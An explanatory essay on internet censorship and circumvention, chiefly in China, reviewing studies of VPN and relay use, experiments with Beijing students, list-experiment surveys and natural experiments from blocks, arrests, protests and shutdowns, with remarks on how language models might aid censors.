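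Machine learning could improve this kind of detection. A classifier can learn to use the size, order and timing of packets to identify connections that probably lead to a relay. Such a classifier differs from a language model because the packets contain no sentences to interpret. The same arithmetic would apply to it as to the hand-written rules.

The measurements described here do not establish that machine learning or language models have changed blocking rates. None of the studies compared blocking before and after a censor adopted either technology. The 2021 rules, the corrected patterns and Henan's sweeping bans were all simple enough for a person to write, but the studies recorded which connections failed, and that seldom reveals how censors chose their rules. Language models would most plausibly help censors indirectly. By 2016, censors were already reading each new release of a circumvention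 tool and writing code to detect it, and a model that can program should speed up this skilled work.

### How many people get through

Estimates of the share of China's internet users who use VPNs range from 3 to 30 percent. The figures near 30 percent date from 2015 and 2018, and the 3 percent figure from 2022. Some of the decline is probably real, because the government began a crackdown on VPNs in 2017 and keeps unapproved ones out of Chinese app stores. One provider, Lantern, had more than 4 million monthly users in China at the beginning of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. But Batke and Edelson warn that many estimates rest on small samples or online surveys, or come with no explanation of the method.

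The Geedge leak contains rare weekly reports on real internet traffic in Xinjiang, covering January to July 2023. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) used them to estimate upper and lower limits for the share of people using VPNs. On an average day, about 48,000 internet addresses in the region contacted Google, more than any other foreign service on Geedge's list. The reports covered two of the three main carriers, so for the lower limit they doubled the number and rounded it up to 100,000 people, or 0.4 percent of the population. For the upper limit, they noted that only about 4 percent of traffic crossing the region's borders went to or came from other countries. They concluded that VPN users probably made up a low single-digit percentage of Xinjiang's population, and probably a single-digit percentage in the rest of China.

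Both ends of the range are uncertain. The average address exchanged only 1.7 megabytes a day with Google, too little to load many web pages, and the researchers suspect most of the attempts failed. Some of the 48,000 may therefore have had no VPN. The upper limit measures traffic rather than people. If a tenth of the population used VPNs for a tenth of their browsing, VPNs would carry only about 1 percent of the traffic.

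Xinjiang is also the most heavily policed region in China, and people there have been severely punished just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) argues that this significantly limits what the data can show about the rest of the country. Fear probably keeps many people in Xinjiang from trying tools they would use elsewhere. But WhatsApp use jumped for a few weeks in 2023 when the app somehow became easier to reach, which shows that demand had not disappeared.

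The estimate may also miss one of the most popular ways of getting past the blocking. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (Habib, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes underground relay services known as airports, which sell subscriptions for a few dollars a month. The customer connects to a machine inside China, which passes the traffic to another machine abroad, reportedly over leased private lines. To anyone watching the customer's connection, this looks like domestic traffic. If airports in Xinjiang worked this way in 2023, the Geedge reports would have counted their customers' browsing as domestic, and the 4 percent would not be an upper limit.

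Habib and colleagues surveyed 1,667 people who already bypassed China's firewall, recruiting them mainly through circumvention forums. Of these, 55 percent used airports (commercial proxy services), and the same share ran their own relays. The survey can't show what share of the population uses either. The researchers also found 3,431 active airports. Local authorities that have prosecuted sellers say a single airport can have thousands or tens of thousands of customers. If airports averaged 1,000 to 10,000 customers each, they would have 3.4 million to 34 million in total, or roughly 0.3 to 3 percent of China's 1.1 billion internet users.

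This calculation is crude because the authorities may prosecute mostly the larger sellers, one operator can run several airports, and it leaves out people with their own relays. Still, it is consistent with the Xinjiang data and the 2022 estimate. The best current guess is that a few percent of internet users in China regularly get past the firewall, and that more do so occasionally. That guess may be out of date, since Chinascope's *Documents on China's Crackdown on Cross-Border Internet Access and VPN Use* describes user reports of a new and tougher campaign in April 2026.

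People who used only airports typically paid $2.80 a month, so the price is a smaller obstacle than finding a service that works and accepting the legal risk. Many people also see little reason to bother. Researchers heard from one user whose mother disapproved of censorship but wouldn't switch to a foreign messaging app for a family chat, because everything else in her life was on WeChat.

Using an airport doesn't guarantee uncensored access either. Of 15 airports that Habib and colleagues tested, 12 blocked Falun Gong websites and nine blocked overseas news outlets. Many customers want Netflix or ChatGPT, and operators who sell access to those services have good reason not to provoke the authorities over politics.

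## Experiments and surveys with citizens

Only a few percent of internet users in China regularly get past the firewall. The rest may be unable to or may not want to. In late 2015, two economists tried to distinguish between these explanations by giving students in Beijing free access to the whole internet and recording which foreign sites they visited.

### Free access for Beijing students

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, describe recruiting undergraduates at two universities for what they presented as a study of students' beliefs in an age of globalisation. The opening survey was answered by 1,807 students. The researchers kept surveying the 331 who already used a circumvention tool but left them out of the experiment, and randomly divided the other 1,476 into four groups. The last survey, in April 2017, was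 completed by 1,372 students, including some of those earlier users. Summaries of the paper give the number of students as 1,800 or 1,400, depending on which survey they count.

The researchers gave 313 students free access to the tool for 18 months. Another 650 got access plus encouragement to read foreign news, 328 got only the encouragement, and 185 got neither. The tool was a premium service worth $25 a month that took less than a minute to set up and then ran by default.

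Only 55 percent of the access-only group ever activated the tool. Missing the message doesn't explain the low uptake, because 86 percent of students offered a free subscription to the video service Youku in the same way activated it within a week. Regular users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, most of all on Google and YouTube. Fewer than 5 percent of them visited foreign news sites more than twice a week.

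The researchers could tell that a student was on YouTube or Twitter but not what she was looking at, because those sites encrypt their pages. Some students may have picked up political news there. But the group's total time on foreign sites did not rise in weeks with more sensitive news, so politics was probably not the main reason they visited.

### Paying students to look

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the researchers sent newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and showed how differently Chinese outlets covered the same events. Students hardly reacted. The researchers then ran four quizzes, each worth $2.50, whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. Among students who had activated the tool, time spent reading the site rose to 5.6 minutes a week.

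The encouraged students kept reading after the money stopped. Averaged over everyone with access, including those who never switched the tool on, they spent 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than the access-only group. That difference is small, but paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes. In the week of the Panama Papers, a huge leak about offshore companies, the encouraged students read more than twice as much as usual. When the free access ended, 23 percent of them paid to renew it. Including those who said they would buy another tool, 52 percent expected to keep their access.

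In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), David Yang drew the lesson that "We need to tell people where to look." The newsletters had done exactly that, with little effect. It took a reason to open the site and read it. (Everyone who got the quizzes had already had the newsletters, so the quizzes might not have worked alone.)

Chen and Yang compare the students to a gambler who believes an unfamiliar slot machine pays badly, so he never plays it and never finds out that he was wrong. Fewer than 1 percent of the students were unaware of censorship, but many thought that foreign papers would add little to what they already read. After the quizzes, encouraged students rated those papers more highly. The experiment can't rule out habit as another explanation for the lasting increase. Fear is a less likely explanation for the original lack of interest, since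 $2.50 would hardly persuade a frightened student to take the risk.

### What the reading changed

By the last survey, students with both access and encouragement correctly answered 0.9 more of the seven questions about recent events that Chinese media had not covered. They were 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the past decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Hardly anyone claimed to have heard of the "Tomorrow Revolution", which the researchers had made up.

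The encouraged students also came to trust the central government less, scoring 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale than students who hadn't been reading foreign news. About 21 percent of those other students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad. Among the encouraged students, the share was 13.5 percentage points higher, but they were no more likely to report taking part in protests. On a ranking that combined all the outcomes, the median encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

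Some of the encouraged students' beliefs became less accurate. The researchers paid students for accurate economic forecasts, and the encouraged group became slightly too pessimistic about the Shanghai stock market and far too optimistic about American growth. These students had replaced one set of sources with another, and the *New York Times*'s coverage of China was not neutral either.

These were students at elite institutions, most of them at what the researchers call the most liberal university in China. They were probably more curious than other citizens, which would make the effects unusually large, but they were also already better informed and had more to gain from the system, which would reduce the effects. The effects were larger among students from poorer families and those whose parents were not Party members, so they may also be larger among the wider public, if people read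 the material at all. The 55 percent activation rate at a liberal university gives little reason to expect high uptake elsewhere.

### Roommates and a simulated campus

Censored news could spread widely even if only a few people read it, as long as they told others. Chen and Yang measured this in dormitory rooms, which usually held four students. A student with no access was about 12 percentage points more likely to know of a censored event if one roommate had learned of it. If each roommate independently had that chance of passing on the news, a student with three informed roommates would have roughly a one in three chance of hearing it from them.

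The low rate may have little to do with censorship. A study of Harvard undergraduates found that politically neutral information spread between friends at a rate of about 10 percent. The dormitory figure also leaves out classmates, relatives and romantic partners, so news may have travelled further than the researchers measured.

They then simulated the whole student body to estimate how many would know about the Panama Papers if access spread:

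1. For each simulated student, the model sets how many roommates actively read foreign news.
2. It estimates the chance that the student, and each of those roommates, learns of the event by reading.
3. It adds the chance that informed roommates pass the news on, using the rates from the experiment.

Giving every student free access raised the share who knew by only 3 percentage points. Encouraging them all as well raised it by another 30, to 98 percent. If the free subscriptions then ended, more than 90 percent would still know. These figures suggest that the firewall could remain effective despite a large increase in access, but not in interest.

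The Panama Papers spread unusually well, and an ordinary censored story would spread less. Of the students with no access and no treated roommates, 56 percent could already answer the question, and with one treated roommate the share rose to 78 percent. The last scenario also assumes that 72 percent of the new readers would pay to continue, well above the 52 percent who renewed or said they would buy another tool, though the two percentages may count different groups. Most importantly, the model holds the government's behaviour fixed. Officials would presumably respond if they saw every student in Beijing reading the *New York Times*.

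The first scenario also doesn't mean that China could safely switch the firewall off. Foreign newspapers can't easily advertise to people who can't open their sites, but without the block they could run the encouragement campaign themselves.

### Noticing the missing page

Most people in China encounter censorship as a link that doesn't open on a domestic site. In the summer of 2013, Roberts tested how readers react to such links. She gave 150 students at two Beijing universities a list of real blog posts on four sensitive subjects, including protests against chemical plants and a rape case involving an official's son. For some students, the first post they chose on one randomly selected subject led to the error page shown for censored posts.

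Those students were more likely than the others to pick the same subject next, and they opened more posts about it overall. They were also more likely to want less political censorship. The effect was strongest among the two-thirds of participants who understood the error page as a sign of censorship. These differences appeared even though the students knew that the researchers were recording what they read.

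But the next post on the subject was one click away. If the platform had deleted the others too, curious readers would have had to look elsewhere, and Roberts's survey of the same participants suggests that few would have bothered. Only 8 percent said they often got past the firewall. Of the rest, just five people cited government regulation as the reason, while most said that it was "too annoying". Noticing censorship seems to increase the wish to read, and friction determines how many people act on it. The reaction can be much larger when people lose something they already use, as Hobbs and Roberts found after China blocked Instagram (*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*).

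Friction also affects who gets around censorship. Most VPN users are under about 35 and tend to have degrees, speak English and follow international politics, according to Stanford FSI's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. So the people who evade the censorship are largely the kind the government has an interest in watching.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Roberts found less discussion of protests on websites and in places where censors deleted more. Websites with stricter censors may attract users who care less about politics, so deletion may not explain the whole difference.

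Losing a post to censors did little to discourage bloggers. Roberts studied 516 bloggers who had lost a post this way, comparing the five posts before the deleted one with the five after it. The share of their writing that was political fell by about 1 percentage point, and they did not measurably post more slowly or write more favorably about the government. The sample excluded people whose whole blog had disappeared and people too frightened to start one. Famous bloggers, whom the state threatens more directly, may react differently.

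### Opinions people keep to themselves

Surveys routinely find that about 90 percent of people in China support the government. Some of them may be lying to the interviewer, and a list experiment can estimate how many. Respondents are randomly split into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view on the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 70 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement.

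For *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in 2020. For *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people in 2018, soon after China abolished the term limit for its president. Chen and Yang had also asked their students a list question. The results differ widely.

| Statement | Survey | Agree when asked directly | Agree by the list method |
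|---|---|---|---|
| Completely trust the central government | Chen and Yang, 2015 | 31% | 30% |
| Trust the central government | Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 90% | 77% |
| Trust the local government | Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 72% | 67% |
| Support ending the presidential term limit | Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | 60% | 37% |
| Support Xi Jinping's leadership | Carter and colleagues, 2020 | about 95% | 65–70% |
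| China's system is better than any other | Carter and colleagues, 2020 | 85–89% | just over 50% |

Carter and colleagues also found that nearly 40 percent of people would avoid a protest because they feared the consequences. When asked directly, only about 5 percent of respondents gave this reason (8 percent of the 64 percent who said they would not protest).

For comparison, a list experiment in Russia put support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 percent, 7 points below the figure from asking people directly. A review of 21 studies found that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by 14 points on average. Carter and colleagues found an average gap of 28.5 points in China.

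They regard even their lower figures as upper limits, because people may suspect that the state is watching an online survey. They note as evidence that support fell further on questions that mentioned the leadership less directly. But those questions were also about something different, since a person can support Xi and still think that another country has a better system.

Careless answers are a bigger worry. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, so their answers look like 50 percent agreement with the sensitive statement. If a fifth of respondents did this, true support of 94 percent would appear as 85 percent, and true fear of 5 percent would appear as 14 percent. Carelessness therefore exaggerates both hidden opposition and hidden fear. It is unlikely to explain all of the results, since about 60 percent of respondents would have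 to answer at random to produce the whole drop in support for Xi. Carter and colleagues report similar results after removing inattentive respondents.

The estimates are imprecise as well. Nicholson and Huang's 77 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from 56 to 97, which includes the 90 percent from direct questioning. Their result on the term limit is firmer. An earlier study that found almost no concealment used face-to-face interviews and statements an acquaintance could check, such as whether someone goes to a sports match every week. Interviewers have reported respondents counting the items on their fingers.

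When people do misreport, fear may not be the only reason. Nicholson and Huang found that people who generally adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. Some Americans also adjust their answers about government, even though they don't risk arrest for what they say.

A majority of people in China probably support the central government, and a sizeable minority hide the fact that they don't. It's much less certain whether that minority is closer to a tenth or a third. Knowing someone's private opinion also isn't enough to predict what they would do. These surveys asked people about their own willingness to protest without showing them a crowd, so someone who said they would stay at home might still join a protest after seeing a thousand neighbours in the square.

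### Getting used to it

Students in Roberts's experiment wanted less censorship after seeing an error page, but people in China see such pages all the time without obvious outrage. In *Normalization of Censorship*, Zirui Yang (2025) argues that censorship comes to seem normal once it reaches beyond politics. His experiments support this argument, since participants who learned that censors also remove non-political material saw censorship as less severe.

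Citizens also take part in censorship by reporting online content. More than half of the respondents in Yang's *Participatory Censorship in Authoritarian Regimes* had done so at some time, and they were more favourable to censorship than the others. They may have reported posts because they already approved of censorship, but reporting also seems to increase support, since support rose in a random group that Yang encouraged to report simulated posts.

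People get used to some forms of state control more than others. For *Knowing Is Disturbing*, Guo and Kostka had 4,507 people in China read about a fictional character, Xiao Zhang, in the summer of 2023. In some versions his posts kept disappearing, and in others he discovered that the authorities were recording his payments, travel and chats. Readers then said how they would feel in his place and what they thought of such practices.

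Surveillance of Xiao Zhang himself damaged attitudes about one and a half times as much as censorship of his own posts. When people were asked about the government's real policies, the version with personal surveillance still lowered support, but the version with personal censorship made no measurable difference. Guo and Kostka think people may have hidden their views on the real policies or found ways to justify those policies. Their interviews also suggest that anger about censorship fades. One person recalled being furious at first about posts that could not appear, then mostly puzzled.

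These results do not show that people approve of losing information they would have wanted. Wang and Mark, in *Internet Censorship in China*, found that support for censorship is higher among people with authoritarian personalities, so part of the acceptance may come from temperament. How people say they feel about a fictional man is also weak evidence of whether they would post or keep quiet themselves.

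### Where a more accurate filter would matter

If few people want a piece of information, blocking more of it gains the censor little. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 would look for a story. A better filter that stops 95 percent of them instead of 80 cuts the number of readers from ten to two or three. If 500 would look, the same improvement cuts it from 100 to 25. A language model would therefore help the censor most on subjects that people already care about.

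Chen and Yang, though, measured whether students would seek out a foreign newspaper, which is narrower than interest in forbidden news. Readers come across a comment like Lin's while looking at something else, and they have good reason to care about it because the chemical plant is near their homes. So the low demand among the Beijing students is weak evidence of how many of her neighbours would read it.

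A filter's accuracy also affects what people notice, and the evidence is mixed on whether greater accuracy would help the government. Roberts's experiment suggests that fewer false positives would help, because fewer readers would run into censorship and become curious. But if Yang is right that removing harmless posts makes censorship seem ordinary, a filter that removed only political material would make each removal look more political. The effect may depend on whether the platform shows an error page, since readers can't notice the removal of a post that never appears, however accurate the filter is.

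Self-censorship may depend more on what people believe about the software than on how well it works. Someone who thinks a machine reads every private message and passes it to the police has a reason to hold back, even if the machine misses most of what it looks for. Deletion alone did not frighten Roberts's bloggers into changing the subject, but a credible claim that software can identify and report them might. A government could make that claim before it had a working system. Guo and Kostka's results suggest that the claim would also cause resentment, since people in their study resented being watched personally more than any other form of control.

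## Natural experiments from sudden blocks, arrests and crises

What people tell researchers about censorship may differ from what they do when a site they use disappears or the government locks down their city. Researchers can't arrange such events, but they can treat them as natural experiments by comparing people's behaviour before and after, ideally alongside behaviour in a similar place that wasn't affected. These comparisons give evidence on reach and outcome, but only for unusual moments.

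### The Instagram block

On 26 September 2014, protesters in Hong Kong began a sit-in over changes to the city's elections. Three days later China blocked Instagram, apparently to keep pictures of police using tear gas from reaching the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts used the block to see how many people would find a way round the firewall rather than give up a site they liked.

Their main data were 419,279 Instagram posts from that September and October that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After the block, anyone posting from there had to use a VPN or a similar tool. The number of people posting in the sample fell from 6,368 a day to 3,376, or 53 percent of the earlier figure. These daily counts don't follow the same individuals, and some of those who remained must have had VPNs already, but many were new to them. VPN Express went from being the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone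 app in China on 28 September to the sixth the next day.

Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 million and 16 million people got past the firewall to keep using Instagram. The range is rough, because the higher figure assumes that 5 percent of China's internet users had been on Instagram, a share taken from a survey about Facebook.

Anyone who had installed a VPN for Instagram could also open everything else the firewall blocked. About six times as many people as usual joined Twitter, and 80 percent of the newcomers chose Chinese as their language, compared with 39 percent of the people already tweeting from China. Nearly 80 percent of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or sports figures. Only 1 percent of their first ten tweets mentioned Hong Kong politics, but by their second day they were bringing it up about as often as established users. Views of blocked Chinese-language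 Wikipedia pages jumped too, including pages on the Tiananmen Square killings, past leaders and the list of websites that China blocks. (Wikipedia's figures don't give readers' locations, so they are weaker evidence.)

The newcomers seem to have been acting out of habit, with little political anger. If the block had made people angry or curious about Instagram, the site should have gained users, but it lost almost half. Those who stayed had been getting more likes and comments before the block than those who left. Twitter sign-ups from the mainland did not rise during the first two days of the protests, and sign-ups in Hong Kong did not jump when Instagram was blocked on the mainland. In an interview with the Open Technology Fund, Hobbs and Roberts said that Instagram users in China had hardly discussed politics before the block and did not start afterwards. These users wanted to see their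 friends' photos, but the tool that restored the photos also opened political sites, which Hobbs and Roberts call a gateway effect.

Some of the effect was still visible in July 2017, when the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo died. Among the Twitter users discussing him, about three times as many had joined in the week after the block as ordinary sign-up rates would predict. Six times as many people as usual had joined that week, so each newcomer was only about half as likely as a typical user to take part, but there were enough of them to enlarge the conversation. By the time Liu died, the government had also made VPNs harder to use, starting within months of the block.

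Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects when a block is sudden, the site has few substitutes, getting around the block also gives access to other blocked sites, and users run little risk of punishment. Something similar may have happened in Pakistan, where *Censorship is Futile* (2014) found that Google searches for circumvention tools spiked when the government blocked content, though search data doesn't show whether people went on to use the tools.

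China could not delete individual photos from a foreign company's platform, so it blocked the whole platform, including photos of pop stars as well as those of tear gas. Software that understood images better would not have helped the firewall here. On a Chinese platform, such software could have removed the protest pictures and left the rest, and few people would have had a reason to download a VPN.

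### The Wuhan lockdown

A crisis can lead more people to circumvent censorship even if the government blocks nothing new. On 23 January 2020 China locked down Wuhan, after local officials had been slow to report a new disease there. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) is based on 1.4 million tweets sent from the mainland between December 2019 and June 2020. The number of people tweeting in Chinese rose by about 40 percent immediately after the lockdown and later settled about 10 percent above its old level. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, the number doubled and was still double its old level a month later.

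If the 10 percent rise applied to all of China's estimated 3.2 million Twitter users, about 320,000 people joined because of the crisis, well under 0.1 percent of the country's internet users.

Unlike the Instagram users, these newcomers went looking for news. Chang and colleagues identified 5,000 accounts popular with Twitter users in China and compared their new followers from the mainland with those from Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall. Relative to Hong Kong, foreign news organisations, citizen journalists and activists gained far more mainland followers, Chinese state media only slightly more, and entertainers slightly fewer. A year later, 88 to 90 percent of the mainland followers still followed the news and political accounts. That overstates how many were still reading, because people who lose interest in an account seldom unfollow it. However, the new users kept tweeting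 at rates similar to those in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

The researchers also counted Wikipedia views in five languages during each country's lockdown. The percentages below are changes in views since December 2019, relative to the change in the rest of Wikipedia in the same language.

| Language | Current leaders | Past leaders | Pages the government had blocked individually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | +86% | +42% | +15% |
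| Persian | −9% | −18% | −16% |
| Russian | +73% | −10% | not measured |
| German | +136% | +21% | not measured |
| Italian | +229% | +17% | not measured |

People naturally read about those in charge during an emergency, but the interest in past leaders and forbidden subjects is more surprising, and it lasted throughout the lockdown only in Chinese. The Chinese pages that gained readers included those on the 1989 killings and the artist Ai Weiwei. The German and Italian increases for past leaders were short spikes unrelated to the lockdowns. Iran had stopped blocking Wikipedia, so Iranians could have read pages on these subjects at any time.

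The comparison uses language as a proxy for country, which is a particular problem for Chinese. Many readers of Chinese-language Wikipedia live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere because the mainland blocks the site, and they may also have become curious about China's leaders that winter. The Twitter results are more reliable because they use people's locations.

More access to forbidden news did not visibly hurt the government. Surveys found that support for the Communist Party rose during the pandemic, though people may have hidden their views. The foreign news that people had begun to follow was also full of reports of America's failures, which could have made China's response look good.

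Better software could have deleted more talk about the virus from Chinese platforms, but that might have sent even more people to foreign sources for news. It also would not have stopped the police from reprimanding Li Wenliang in early January, a mistake that made the crisis worse. Li, a Wuhan doctor, had warned colleagues about the disease in a private chat. The authorities found and understood his message, and punished him because they wanted to prevent alarm, so more accurate software would have helped the same officials find more doctors to punish.

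### Did Weibo spread protests?

Qin and colleagues estimated that Weibo links between cities raised the chance of a protest in one city soon after a protest in another. This is hard to establish because cities closely connected online also tend to share industries and migrant workers, and their residents tend to phone each other. A wave of unpaid wages could cause protests in two such cities even if nobody in either city had read about the other's protest.

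The researchers assembled 1,172 protests from mid-2006 to 2013, using reports from the broadcaster Radio Free Asia, and 1,558 strikes from 2007 to 2013, mostly recorded by the Hong Kong group China Labor Bulletin. They measured the connection between two cities by how often people in one reposted messages from the other on unrelated subjects. Then they calculated each city's exposure to protest on each day:

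*exposure of city i = the sum, over every other city j, of (connection between i and j) × (protests in j in the previous two days)*

If Weibo spread protests, cities with higher exposure should have had more of them, after allowing for lasting differences between cities, nationwide day-to-day changes, and distance. The researchers also checked the years before Weibo existed, using the connections that formed later. If shared industries or family ties were responsible, the same pattern should have appeared in those years. The estimated effect was 0.03 before Weibo, which could have been chance, and 0.17 between 2010 and 2013.

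The 0.17 means that one protest led, on average, to protests in 0.17 more cities within two days. Each city had about a 0.2 percent chance of a protest on a given day, so the expected number among the 247 other cities was 0.49. Adding 0.17 to 0.49 gives the 34 percent increase. The estimate for strikes is less certain because it was not statistically significant in some of the researchers' checks.

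In January 2013 a worker in Guangzhou who was owed wages set off a bomb he was wearing, killing one person. People in nine closely connected cities were the first to repost the news. Within two days three of those cities had protests, over labour rules in Shanghai, a polluting factory in Shenzhen and seized farmland in Shanwei. There is no direct evidence that the bombing inspired any of them, but such sequences appear to have been more common than chance would produce. A protest was much more likely to set off another about the same cause than one about a different cause. But there were so many protests about other causes that their combined effect was 60 percent larger.

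Tighter censorship may have weakened this contagion. Between 2014 and 2017, when the government controlled online media more strictly, the estimated spread of protests fell by half, while the spread of strikes, which worried the government less, hardly changed. The researchers had no Weibo data for those years, so they reused the earlier connections. Many users were also moving to WeChat, but a general move away from Weibo should have reduced the spread of strikes too, so censorship is a plausible reason for the difference.

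The study also gives a rough idea of what faster censorship could achieve. The researchers compared the speed of reposting with the speed of deletion and calculated that about a third of the people who would have reposted a forbidden post had already done so when censors removed it. Software that stopped every forbidden post before publication would prevent those reposts too. Yet most of the posts that seem to have spread protests were not forbidden. In a random sample of 1,000 posts containing protest keywords, 15 called for action and received 15 reposts in total, while 164 discussed the causes of a protest and received 3,389.

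### The Saudi arrests

Saudi Arabia did not control Twitter, the platform its citizens used for political argument. The government could ask Twitter to remove a post, but Twitter did not always agree, so the government jailed people instead. Pan and Siegel (2020), in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent*, identified 49 well-known Saudis imprisoned in connection with their online activity between 2010 and early 2017. They included Mohamed al-Arefe, a cleric with millions of followers, and Loujain al-Hathloul, who had live-tweeted her attempt to drive into the country when women were banned from driving.

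Prison did change how they wrote. The researchers had Arabic speakers rate tweets from −1 for criticism to +1 for support. Among the 25 people who had been released and still had active accounts, the average rating of tweets about the regime was −0.7 in the month before arrest and +0.15 in the month after release. Over the following year it became negative again, but less so than before the arrests. They also tweeted less, and their calls for protest, already rare, almost disappeared.

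A sample of about 30,000 of their followers instead became more critical of the royal family after the arrests and called more often for a constitutional monarchy or democracy. Fourteen prominent critics who resembled the prisoners but had stayed free kept criticising the government.

The way Pan and Siegel chose the followers may exaggerate this backlash. They sampled only people who had interacted with the prisoner's account both before and after the arrest, which left out anyone too frightened to do so again. Of all the accounts that ever interacted with the prisoners, 13 percent did so only before the arrest, perhaps because some people lost interest and others were afraid. The total number of replies, mentions and reposts did not fall, which is evidence against widespread fear, but newcomers may have replaced people who dropped out. The 13 prisoners without active accounts are also missing,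 and prison may have silenced them most completely.

Pan and Siegel expect a backlash mainly where the arrest of a famous person doesn't make ordinary people feel more at risk. Saudi Arabia has since punished lesser-known people harshly too. The New Republic reported a 20-year sentence for Abdulrahman Al Sadhan, an aid worker accused of running a pseudonymous Twitter account that parodied members of the government. Threats to a whole population can succeed where technical blocking fails. *Analyzing protest mobilization on Telegram* contrasts Russia and Belarus, which tried and failed to block Telegram, with Hong Kong in 2020, where people took down their social media accounts after China imposed a harsh security law.

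The Saudi police did not need software to find a cleric with millions of followers, but a language model would help them find thousands of minor critics whose posts no officer had time to read. It would not reveal who was behind a pseudonym, but it could put ordinary users in real danger and so remove one of the conditions for a backlash.

### China's protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people. Parts of the city had been under Covid restrictions for more than three months, and many people believed barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan and other cities, and on many university campuses. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called for Xi Jinping to step down.

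For a few days the censors could not keep up. People flipped videos, added filters or filmed one phone's screen with another, so the copies no longer matched those the platforms had already banned. Others sent footage to Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, who posted it on Twitter for anyone in China with a VPN. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the internet regulator told companies including Tencent and ByteDance to add censorship staff, which is unusually direct evidence that they had too few people to review posts.

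Censors had coped much better a month earlier, when a man hung banners against Xi and the Covid policy from a Beijing bridge. They quickly removed the pictures and restricted searches for ordinary words, including the name of the bridge. No crowd formed, but in November protesters chanted some of his slogans.

Censors had also dealt with Covid policy before. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) examined articles that censors removed in 2022. Censorship of a single incident was usually concentrated in one period, but articles about the Covid rules kept appearing whenever something else went wrong, despite the risk of removal.

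This is probably the case where a better understanding of content would have helped the censors most. A model that understood video could have recognised a flipped or refilmed clip of a crowd within seconds, and people in some cities might not have learned in time that other cities had protests. But people were angry about the lockdowns they were living under, which no model could have hidden from them.

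The street protests ended within days, after police filled the sites and searched people's phones for VPNs and foreign apps. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests probably hastened the decision, but how much they contributed is uncertain, because the virus was already spreading fast and the policy had become very expensive.

### Nepal's platform ban

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, for failing to register under new rules. Four days later, thousands of mostly young people marched on parliament in Kathmandu. Police killed 19 people that day, and the government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned parliament and the homes of politicians, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

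People were angry before the ban. About one in five young people was unemployed, and large numbers had left to work abroad. For weeks, videos had contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children with the lives of everyone else. Many circulated on TikTok, which had registered and was not blocked.

The ban probably explains why the protest happened that week and why it attracted people who might otherwise have stayed at home. Families used the blocked apps to talk to relatives overseas, and small businesses used them to sell goods. Like China's block of Instagram, the sudden ban disrupted the habits of people who were not especially political. But the ban ended before the government fell, so the killings are a better explanation for the second day's violence. Madagascar had no comparable platform ban, yet five weeks later protests that had begun over water and power cuts drove its president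 from office. Nepal's government might have survived if it had not blocked Facebook, but young people would still have been angry with it.

A language model would have made little difference, because Nepal's officials had no power to delete posts from Facebook. They wanted the companies to register partly so that they could demand removals.

### Cutting off the internet

Some governments shut down the internet when they expect unrest, but studies give little support to the idea that this reliably stops protests. *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Navid Hassanpour, 2014) found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo after the Egyptian government cut off the internet and mobile phones in January 2011. With no news at home, people had more reason to go out and talk to others. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Jan Rydzak, 2019) linked shutdowns in India to an increase in violent protest,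 perhaps because a riot needs less coordination than a peaceful march. *Pulling the Plug* (Anita Gohdes, 2015) found that Syrian government forces killed more people during network outages, which suggests that a shutdown may also cover or support an attack.

All such studies are hard to interpret because governments cut the internet when they expect trouble. Protests would often have grown on those days anyway, so a shutdown can look as if it caused them. A blackout can also bias results in the opposite direction, because it stops witnesses from reporting protests, and a researcher who counts news reports may conclude that there were few.

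Recent cases are just as hard to interpret. Tanzania cut internet access as protests broke out on its election day, 29 October 2025, and people kept protesting for days despite the blackout and a curfew. In Iran, protests over the collapse of the currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the government cut almost all internet access. Huge crowds were on the streets that night and the next, and security forces killed thousands of people. The protests then dwindled. The killings alone could explain the decline, but the blackout also kept people from learning where others were gathering and delayed news of how many had died.

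A total internet shutdown blocks harmless messages along with dangerous ones, and it severely disrupts shops, banks and the government's own offices. Language models could help a government censor more selectively, with less disruption, but only on services it controls. Iran has spent years building a domestic network that can keep approved services running without foreign access. If most Iranians used domestic messaging apps, the government could use a language model to remove talk of protest while people kept paying their bills online, but it can't do this as long as they prefer encrypted foreign apps, where it can't read the messages.

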